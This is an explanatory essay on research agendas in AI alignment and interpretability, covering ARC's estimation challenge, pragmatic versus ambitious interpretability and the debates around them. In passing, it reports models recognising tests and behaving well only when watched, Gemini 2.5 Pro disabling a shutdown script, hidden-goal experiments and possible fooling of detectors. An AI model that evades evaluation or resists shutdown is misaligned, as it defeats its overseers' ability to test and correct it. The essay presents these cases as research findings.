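People can enjoy the second-largest-number problem without caring about AI risk, but the Alignment Research Center, which set it, expects that modern machine learning would produce severely misaligned systems if scaled up far enough. The center's interest in estimates comes from a plan it sets out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Developers would build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for the kinds of input most likely to set it off, and train the model to behave better on those inputs. To do this, they need to know how often the model fails, which is hard to measure when failures are very rare.

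Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million inputs. If the conditions are independent, all three hold about once in 10<sup>18</sup> inputs, so observing a report by sampling would take roughly that many runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs. The example assumes the conditions are known to be independent, and establishing that is the hard part, but it shows how much knowledge of a network's structure could reduce the sampling needed.

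Testing has another problem besides rarity. The Alignment Research Center points out in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", the fake opportunities to misbehave that testers set up.

The explanations the centre wants may disappoint people who entered the field to understand neural networks. They could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a human, as long as an algorithm can use them to produce good estimates. The researcher's puzzle is to invent that algorithm, and if it works, nobody needs to learn what a particular network is doing. The centre describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

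### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this assumes that a network's behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that any apparently outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture about circuits (the logic circuits found in computers, not the parts of a neural network).

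The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. If such a circuit reads and writes strings of 30 bits, about a million of its inputs end in ten zeros. If it scrambled its inputs at random, each of those would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should do so. The chance that none would is less than 1 in 10<sup>440</sup>. Yet for some circuits none do, and the reason is obvious. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten ones.

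According to the conjecture, there is always a reason, and one short enough to write down. More exactly, there exists a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit and a hint. For every circuit with the outrageous property, at least one reasonably short hint makes the checker accept. For 99% of random circuits, no hint does. (The general version uses strings of 3*n* bits and *n* zeros, and "fast" and "short" mean that time and length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.)

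An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 for every input. The researchers dropped it partly because a checker could pass by trying a few random inputs, without using any explanation. Theorists spend much of their time on this kind of repair, and the revised conjecture has most of the features that attract them. It is precise and closely related to a famous question in complexity theory. Replacing 99% with 100% would make it equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. It is less clear what would count as a solution. The centre suspects that, if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, though someone might still find a checker that very probably works.

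A trained network is supposed to resemble the outrageous circuits because it performs far better than a network with random weights would. The centre says that if the conjecture proved false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. A note on the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls belief in the conjecture partly "load-bearing" for the centre's agenda. The note also says that the centre formulated the conjecture in 2023, had not worked on it directly for a while, and considered it interesting in its own right.

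Outside researchers took up the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, from March 2025, proves that the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself, given one extra assumption. That October, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) brought the conjecture closer to AI in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They showed that a very wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function, the rule each neuron applies to its total input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. They proposed networks that meet this condition as candidates for the conjecture.

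### Three people who came from theory

Aaronson planned to spend a year on leave at OpenAI. By January 2024, he was telling The Texas Orator (2024) that the leave would last "a couple of years", and he was still working on alignment puzzles more than three years after it began. He had known about the arguments for AI risk since about 2005 but had kept his distance, partly because he doubted that superintelligent AI was near and partly because he didn't see what anyone could usefully do about it. By 2022 he had become more optimistic about alignment research. Christiano and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory, and systems such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to test their ideas on and made the worry seem prudent. He came to find the danger believable and the problems workable at about the same time, so we can't tell from his account which mattered more. Quantum computing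 remained his "main intellectual love". He also admitted that he had waited until alignment was respectable, and that his reasons for waiting might be self-serving.

Jesse Hoogland describes a different order of events. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he says that his curiosity about AI slowly gave way to dread. He studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam, and both his theses applied physics to learning machines. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 and thought somebody should work on the problem, but that it was still a long way off. After his master's degree, he spent a year on a health technology start-up. Then the first AI coding assistants persuaded him that there might not be much time, and he switched to AI safety.

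When Hsu pressed him about the dread, Hoogland returned to curiosity, saying that once in the field he had mostly followed the research that resonated with him. He suggested that people may need dread to enter the field, but after that "curiosity is enough to find you a niche". His niche was singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how models learn when many different settings of their weights behave identically. He also had a practical reason to choose it, because it shares much of its mathematics with statistical physics and he knew more of that background than most people in the field. He co-founded Timaeus, a research organisation that applies the theory to AI safety. He says that on most days he no longer takes the dread home. Kuhn described a very similar difference between the motive for entering and the motive for the daily work.

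Timaeus built on the ideas of Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet tells Filan that he came to deep learning because he suspected it had real scientific content. He opened a book on singular learning theory by the statistician Sumio Watanabe that "seemed designed to nerd-snipe" him. When Alexander Oldenziel, a researcher interested in alignment, asked what the theory could contribute, Murfet first said he didn't think it was useful. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and thinking harder about how fast AI was improving.

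AI had also weakened Murfet's reason for doing pure mathematics. He says he saw mathematics as a collective human effort to understand the world, and was never driven by competition or the wish to solve tricky problems. He could contribute something that might otherwise take decades to arrive, but that seemed less worthwhile if a machine would soon do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents' worth of electricity. By 2024, most of his research was "motivated by applications to alignment". He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

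Murfet distinguishes a love of puzzles from a wish to understand. When AI can prove theorems, someone who enjoys puzzles can go on solving them, much as people still play chess, but someone who wants to make a discovery happen sooner has to look for work where a human contribution still counts.

All three were interested in learning machines or the theory behind them before they worked on alignment, and changed direction when AI improved. Like Bengio's and Hinton's, their careers don't show how common the pattern is.

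### Problems written for outsiders

Other theorists may be willing to help but have no problem to start on. In November 2025, Murfet and two colleagues organised a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney. They wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point", and made producing guiding questions a primary aim. Timaeus had a similar plan from its founding. *Announcing Timaeus* proposed to bring scientists into alignment through concrete projects and a university course modelled on the mathematical methods courses that physicists take. The UK AI Security Institute also seeks out researchers from other fields through a funding programme, the Alignment Project.

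The best record of who takes up alignment puzzles comes from a contest that the Alignment Research Center launched in June 2026. Contestants received networks with random weights and had to estimate their average outputs within a fixed budget of computation. The security engineer jamesrahenry, in *Predicting a network without running* (2026), reports that the first phase drew 311 entrants, among whom he came 133rd. He understood the contest's safety purpose well and explains it, but he also says that the problem suited him and that taking part was fun. That phase offered $50,000 in prizes, which gave people another reason to enter, and nobody seems to have asked the other entrants why they took part.

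Some participants behaved as curious people would. Twenty published their findings. Two teams independently discovered that multiplying a standard formula's answer by about 0.992 makes it roughly three times more accurate, and nobody has been able to derive the number. Other participants focused on raising their scores. Some made hundreds of submissions to learn the peculiarities of the 50 networks used for the public ranking, which did nothing to solve the general problem. The organisers removed two top-ranked entries whose results no known method could explain.

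The Alignment Research Center had foreseen some of this. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the centre offered separate prizes for the method that most improved its understanding, and said it was less interested in fine-tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. A precise target attracts people who like precise targets, and some of them will keep pursuing it after progress on it no longer reflects progress on the underlying problem.

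Nearly every late write-up of the first phase disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. One researcher produced an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor, and wondered whether "curious sidekick" now better described the human's role. The centre had encouraged the use of agents, partly to find out how much AI could contribute to its research. Problems that are clearly stated and have measurable success appeal to theorists, but they are also easy to hand to an AI agent, so human curiosity may matter more in future for finding problems than for solving them.

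### What a tractable problem leaves out

Simplifying a problem to make it solvable can remove what made it important, as it does with the contest networks. Their weights are random, so they have learned nothing, have no goals and cannot deceive anyone. The centre's estimation problem also leaves out the large question of whether a model cleverer than the detector could fool it. If one could, even a perfect estimate of how often the detector reports a catastrophe would be of limited use. The centre acknowledges this problem and says it has a separate approach to it.

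The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defends studying random networks as a first step. It wants researchers to learn to estimate the behaviour of an untrained network, then adapt the method to follow each step of training, so that the explanation grows along with the network. Random networks also have the least structure to exploit, so if a method can match sampling on them, ARC expects it to do much better on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure. A later reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes the eventual goal as a single explanation of a trained trillion-parameter network, about the same size as the network, that would let an algorithm answer random questions about it.

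Early results have been mixed. In 2025 the centre reported an algorithm that competes with sampling on very wide random networks. It also reported partial progress on two-layer networks with only one trained layer, which it called "ultimately a fairly narrow setting". In the first phase of the contest, where the networks were narrower and much deeper, sampling did better than pure formulas. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula would have come about fifth. The contestant jamesrahenry found that formulas do better as networks get wider and shallower. The second phase, which closed in October, used networks four times as wide and half as deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

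Murfet faces the same objection with a different theory. He thinks the central problem is that training may embed a model's abilities more deeply than the good behaviour developers add later, so that the good behaviour breaks first when circumstances change. He wants to define this depth as a geometric quantity that researchers can measure during training. When Filan asked how this would help, Murfet said it was hard to say exactly how, but that anyone tackling the problem would need this kind of understanding. He thought it had been reasonable in 2023 to wonder whether the theory was only a nerd-snipe, but that a year of experiments on how networks develop had made it much less speculative. Those experiments support the claim that the theory describes learning, but they don't yet show that anyone can use it to keep a model's good behaviour from breaking.

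## The case for letting risk decide what to study

Neel Nanda entered interpretability hoping for the kind of complete explanation that the Alignment Research Center still wants. He discovered the Fourier transform inside a network trained to do modular addition by studying its weights, and told 80,000 Hours that such results made him think researchers might eventually understand everything important in a model. He still thinks that goal was worth trying for, but says it hasn't worked out very well. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be "a medium big deal".

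In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this change of mind into advice for the field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges researchers to choose problems for their relevance to safety and to check their progress on proxy tasks. These are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal, called a North Star, that nobody can test yet.

Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and used the difference to steer the model away from the idea that it was being tested. It then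 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to do this for an existing model. Nanda and colleagues think it unlikely that the steering introduced some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they say researchers must check for this.

### What the argument assumes

The first premise of this case is that the main priority is for AGI to go well. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to abandon a beautiful problem if solving it would not affect how AGI goes.

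They also want their work to be useful within about ten years, partly because they think AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five. They would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. In their view, long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark".

The demand for feedback depends on a third premise, that researchers easily fool themselves. The evidence for this is mostly the team's own experience. For example, the team spent months in 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures it didn't know how to interpret.

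The fourth premise is that an intellectually satisfying result may be neither true nor important. Nanda separates these problems in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared. An objective test helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, while the North Star helps them judge whether it is useful. A researcher might pass the objective test by predicting perfectly how a tiny network will respond to an edit, yet learn nothing that matters for safety.

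Finally, Nanda and colleagues expect the field to do too much curiosity-driven basic science relative to its value, "because it's what many researchers find most appealing". Enjoyment draws people to a problem even when solving it has little value to others. Nanda and colleagues want some of the field to keep doing this work, but they disagree among themselves about how much. Their advice is for the next person deciding what to work on, and it would stop applying if enough people followed it. They don't count how many researchers do each kind of work, and they admit it's hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Enjoyment is also not the only incentive, because funders who worry about catastrophe pay people to work on safety.

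### What a purely curious reader can reject

Someone who only wants to know how networks work can reject the first premise, and with it any deadline set by the arrival of AGI. The claim that there is too much basic science also doesn't apply to them, because it means too much for making AGI go well. Nanda and colleagues largely accept this, writing that people whose goal is scientific understanding probably have less need for a North Star or a theory of change (an account of how their work will lead to a good outcome).

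They still consider it vital to validate insights on objective tasks, and a curious researcher has just as much reason to avoid being fooled. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular change to the model. Olah and colleagues set a very similar standard for circuits in 2020.

The newer standard is stricter in one respect, because Nanda and colleagues don't want researchers to state their evidence purely in interpretability terms. They give little weight to finding that a feature has some causal effect and seems, from the examples that activate it, to represent being tested. They would be more impressed if steering with a vector made from prompts about testing made a model blackmail people more often. By this standard, most of the evidence for curve detectors would count for less, since it concerns how neurons respond and not how the network labels photographs. A curious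 researcher can reasonably object that a neuron's responses are the right thing to measure if the question is what the neuron detects.

### Rules for following curiosity

Nanda and colleagues want researchers to keep their curiosity, which they call "genuinely powerful for generating research insights". They distinguish focused projects, which start from a proxy task, from exploratory projects, in which researchers let curiosity drive their decisions and use a proxy task at the end, and they set rules for exploratory projects.

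A researcher should begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways and is likely to produce interesting results whichever theory of safety turns out to be right. Examples include studying how reasoning models compute their answers, why deployed models deceive people, and whether models have goals. Toy models and tiny language models don't qualify, because their quirks may not appear in larger systems. Nanda and colleagues accept that projects on these models can be great, but they want such projects to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task. A project on the modular-addition network that drew Nanda in would now have to meet this higher standard.

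The researcher then explores freely for a fixed time. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and recommends stopping every few days to ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, the researcher looks for a proxy task that the new insight can help with, ideally while talking to someone outside the project. A researcher who can't find one may extend the time once, again with a limit, but should otherwise move on.

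Elsewhere in the post, Nanda and colleagues soften these rules considerably. They say readers can treat the two-week mark as a check-in and carry on if they see signs of progress. Someone developing a new network architecture will need longer, and a researcher can spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and then try another. Nanda and colleagues mainly want to prevent people from drifting for months without ever deciding to continue. They also think the limits matter less for a team with excellent taste and early access to new models, such as Lindsey's.

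The team often recommends that less experienced researchers choose a tentative proxy task at the start and change it as they learn. The team worked this way when it read through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training. It found some awareness of being tested and odd expressions of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". The team says its work was much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

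Researchers may weaken the method by choosing the proxy task after they have had the insight, because they can then pick a test that suits the insight, even if they make an honest prediction before running the test. Nanda and colleagues openly acknowledge this, and recommend that researchers regularly look for ways a proxy could differ from what they care about.

### What a model learns when it learns to reason

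Nanda and colleagues illustrate exploratory work with a project they supervised, in which Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know what further training adds when it turns a base model into a reasoning model. A base model has learned only to continue text. The further training leads it to write out a long series of steps before answering, which makes it much better at mathematics.

They first had a reasoning model write solutions and measured how far the base model's predictions differed from the reasoning model's at each word or part of a word. This measure, KL divergence, is Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the reasoning model gives to a possible next word and *q*(*x*) is the base model's. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 1%. If we treat every other word as a single alternative,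 the divergence is about 2.3 bits. It would be zero if both models gave "Wait" 50%.

The two models differed little in most places. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back to correct a mistake. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" and let the base model continue, it was fairly good at going back. This led them to hypothesize that the base model can already do these things but is bad at determining when to do them.

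To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model only signals when to take a particular kind of step. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes the full version. They sorted about 430,000 sentences of model reasoning into categories and found, for each category, a direction in the base model's activations that produces that kind of step. As the base model writes, the reasoning model's activations determine which direction to add and where, while the base model's weights stay the same.

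If the hypothesis is right, the hybrid should score nearly as well as the reasoning model. In 2025 the researchers reported that the hybrid closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models. A 2026 revision of the paper shows that the result depends heavily on how the reasoning model learned to reason. The table compares three reasoning models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

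| How the reasoning model learned | Base model, school maths | Hybrid, school maths | Reasoning model, school maths | Gap closed, school maths | Gap closed, harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% | 14% |

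The hybrid closed an average of about 76% of the gap for four models of different sizes that learned by reinforcement alone, but less than a tenth for four that learned by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas imitation also changes the abilities themselves. They acknowledge that the second result could instead be because their steering method is too weak to reproduce what those models learned.

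The controls support the first conclusion. In two of the reinforcement-trained models, the hybrid closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random places also made the smaller model slightly worse, but it still closed 28% of the gap for the larger one, so correct timing doesn't explain all of the improvement. The researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the text in the reinforcement-trained hybrids, so they probably weren't just giving the base model the answers.

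This project shows the rules working well. The researchers followed a surprising pattern, turned it into a claim that could fail, and tested it on scores that people outside interpretability understand. The claim passed, but the test did not establish how widely it held. The researchers learned that it mostly failed for models trained by imitation only after they tested more models for another version of the paper. The project's connection to safety also comes almost entirely from the choice of setting, and Nanda and colleagues say the task needed no other link. Someone with no interest in safety could have done the same research.

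### Can the work still be beautiful?

Nanda and colleagues sympathise with readers who care about both scientific beauty and making AGI go well, and note that people are often more productive when they find their work exciting. They think the two aims are fairly compatible, because some pragmatic projects, such as working out why Claude Opus 4.5 was deceptive, also satisfy the desire for scientific beauty. They admit that they might choose other projects if they cared only about satisfying their curiosity.

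Their preference for simple methods may be harder for such readers to accept. They believe that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are biased towards fancy techniques, and recommend trying the simplest method first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it could finish a series of maths problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they never had to look at its activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

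Researchers who love completeness give up more when risk decides what they study. Nanda and colleagues think that networks have some legible structure, which drives much of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They are content to leave the messy part unexplained if the legible part is enough for a safety task. Someone trying to account for every error of a 432-weight network can't leave that part out.

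### The critics who came first

Stephen Casper made a related case in his 12-post series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* in 2023. He pointed to a large gap between interpretability research and its engineering uses, and asked why a field that hoped to help align powerful AI wasn't producing more helpful tools for real problems. Later that year, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disagreed with most of Nanda's list of 20 ways the research might help. His main objection was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it".

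Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that the original goal of mechanistic interpretability is possible. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by following each molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. An explanation that short has to leave things out, and they expect it to lose the unusual cases where risks often arise. They also cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers worked for months to find components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

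Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that the field survives partly because it attracts "researchers with neat aesthetic tastes". This would explain the oversupply that Nanda and colleagues describe, but Hendrycks and Hiscott offer no evidence about researchers' tastes. They also favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and have used it in their own work.

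Interpretability has become more useful since Casper and Segerie wrote. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and had several teams compete to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won. Nanda and colleagues still say this test was far from perfect, because the teams had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents that a clever search could find. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours about probes that detect a harmful request even when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing it, and that need little enough compute to run whenever people use the model. In August 2025, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of successes was "rising fast", although he and his colleagues were still used to scepticism and dismissal.

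These successes partly answer Casper. Segerie's objection holds only in some cases. Reading and prompting were enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but Nanda and colleagues can't think of another method they would expect to beat steering for Sonnet's awareness of tests. Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about complete explanations remain, and Nanda now largely shares them. Probes and steering also use patterns spread across a model's activations, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

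*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite complaint about the new approach. It warns that interpretability takes extra resources but has to compete with methods that don't look inside a model, so the projects that survive are the ones that score best, whether or not they explain anything. Nanda and colleagues answer a similar worry by saying that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal did. This is a good reply as long as researchers keep building such tests, which takes more effort than reusing an existing benchmark.

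### How much time is left

The case for quick results is stronger if AI is about to change very fast. Nanda and colleagues particularly value work that produces useful results within two to five years. They think the scenarios where AI advances quickly are the most important to influence, and that today's models are better stand-ins for dangerous systems if those systems arrive soon.

Since they wrote, some forecasts have shortened sharply. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts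 at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

These forecasts can change quickly. In August the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines had barely changed. Even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November. The forecasters published the new numbers quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusion.

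Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI research rapidly without more computing power or much new data from the world. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

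The value of slow research depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose a basic-science project needs slightly more than three years to produce anything useful, and would be worthless if such an explosion happened first. On Erdil's estimate, the project keeps 80% to 90% of its expected value, so its results would need to be up to 1.25 times as valuable as those of a project that produces results immediately. On Kokotajlo's, they would need to be more than twice as valuable. Even that may not rule the project out, since Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science might occasionally produce far more valuable insights. The calculation also treats all futures as equally important. Nanda and colleagues think it matters most to influence the futures where AI arrives soon, and anyone who agrees should require more from slow projects.

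People who expect very little time can still choose theoretical work. According to Patel's summary of the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, said in November 2026 that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. If they do much of the research, a precisely stated problem might help them even if no human has time to solve it.

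## The case that curiosity serves safety better than planning

Some people whose main goal is to prevent a catastrophe think that choosing research for its expected usefulness is a poor way to prevent one. They argue that open-ended inquiry produces the most useful discoveries, and that researchers who have to justify each project in advance will settle for smaller discoveries. If they are right, even someone who isn't particularly curious about neural networks has a reason to fund people who are.

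### Breakthroughs without a theory of change

One of the fullest statements of this view is a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The commenter is almost certainly Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, because others in the discussion call him Richard and he mentions his research on "coalitional agency". Ngo is sceptical of choosing work by its theory of change, by comparative advantage or by whether it will pay off within ten years. He expects such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which he says often come from "a drive to uncover deep truths".

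Ngo says, in what he calls a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify in advance a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then trying to do so before inventing the theory. He also asks what would have happened if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. Darwin would have struggled with that rule, since he arrived at natural selection in 1838 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

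Ngo makes a claim about prediction and a claim about incentives, and the first could be true without the second. If funders accept a loose story about future benefits, nobody has to give up a deep question. Asking researchers for such a story does harm only if they respond by choosing projects whose benefits are easy to describe. Nanda and colleagues require only a promising setting at the start of an exploratory project, so Ngo's objection applies more to their focused projects and their general outlook.

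Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, seems to have written the main reply. He believes "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from the incremental approaches Ngo was criticising, so anyone who thinks they can succeed should generally favour them. In another reply, apparently Nanda's, the writer agrees. They don't expect anything to "solve" alignment but think incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. In their view, searching for a new paradigm might reduce it further or "waste a ton of time".

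Shah also argued that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this beforehand. Ngo then narrowed his complaint. He regretted grouping people who gather evidence to persuade politicians with people who use engineering to make models better aligned, and he put almost all of Shah's examples in the engineering group. He said he wanted more scientific work, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was aligned. He said engineering might also reduce the risk, but only if people got lucky.

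Shah found Ngo's views hard to reconcile, because Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah thinks success in complicated situations usually follows an S-shaped curve, on which small improvements matter most when the outcome is in doubt. On the standard version of this curve, the benefit of a small improvement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1%, so the same improvement raises the chance of success roughly 25 times as much when *p* is 50%. Someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain should therefore expect ordinary engineering to help.

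The argument fails if people can't tell which changes are improvements. Shah mentions this possibility but thinks few people hold that view. Ngo comes fairly close, saying he feels confused about whether much AI safety work is good, bad or neutral. But the same doubt applies to curiosity, which also drove much of the progress in AI, as another commenter pointed out.

### The failures that nobody remembers

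Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. To compare curiosity with planning, we would also need to know how many people followed their curiosity for years and found nothing, and how many planned projects failed. Neither side in the discussion gives either number.

Whether curiosity beats planning depends partly on how often curiosity-driven projects succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that every planned project produces 5 units of value, while a curiosity-driven project produces 1,000 units if it leads to a breakthrough and nothing otherwise. If one curiosity-driven project in 100 succeeds, they average 10 units each, twice as much as planned projects. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, they average 1 unit, a fifth as much as planned projects. Newton's career is equally compatible with both rates, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

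A lack of breakthroughs is also weak evidence. Even at the higher rate, a field that completed 100 curiosity-driven projects would have a 37% chance of producing no breakthrough. Shah's claim about incremental progress has a similar weakness, because small advances could easily make up most of the progress even if they all depended on a few large ones.

Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected science may produce more of the largest successes. They think persevering with a great idea is easy, but "figuring out which ideas are the great ones" is hard. Anyone who recommends curiosity therefore needs a reason to think it leads researchers to good ideas.

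One possible reason comes from a reader named Dan, who suggests in a comment on Bau's essay about Galileo that "curiosity is fostered by the prospect of making clear progress". On this account, Galileo was curious about Jupiter because a telescope could settle questions that people could previously only speculate about. If curiosity works like this, it helps researchers notice when a question has become answerable, perhaps before they could explain why in a grant application. But a question can be answerable without mattering for safety, and safety researchers, unlike Newton, may have to make discoveries that serve a particular purpose by a particular date.

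### A distant goal with measurable steps

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of complete reverse-engineering a few days after Nanda's team announced that it was giving up on it. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He offered two reasons for trying to understand networks fully even though partial methods bring quicker benefits.

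The first argument is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values as the program runs, but each experiment reveals little, and the results may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program directly, and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when researchers can't distinguish between explanations from behaviour alone, for example when a model may be scheming.

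His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why an alignment method works can better predict which changes would break it. People who don't know this are like someone who switches a program's settings on and off until a bug disappears, and can't tell when it will return.

Gao praises open-ended exploration as "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs", but he also considers good feedback essential and thinks ambitious work already has it. For instance, researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict the feature's activations, putting the predicted values into the model and checking whether the model still performs well. Gao admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests. He wants the field to start with weaker tests and gradually make them stricter.

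This is a plan, though a long one. It differs from Ngo's position because Gao knows what he wants to build. It also differs from pragmatic interpretability, because Gao's tests measure how well researchers understand a model, while Nanda and colleagues think people should judge ambitious work by what it achieves on other tasks.

Gao illustrates the field's progress with a comparison. In 2022, researchers found a circuit for a simple language task that contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. He hopes researchers can produce a fully interpretable equivalent of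 GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if Gao would settle for explanations that are only more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, but still wanted people to pursue most of these projects, partly because the results seemed more likely to apply to future systems. Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that using a simple warning signal to correct a model makes the model more likely to hide what the signal detects.

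Barez and colleagues largely agree about this trade-off. In their survey's comparison of research approaches, they rate ambitious interpretability high for robustness to deception but low for scalability, and pragmatic interpretability medium for robustness and high for scalability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. They note that ambitious work has so far produced results mainly in small, controlled settings.

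### What happens if you steer it?

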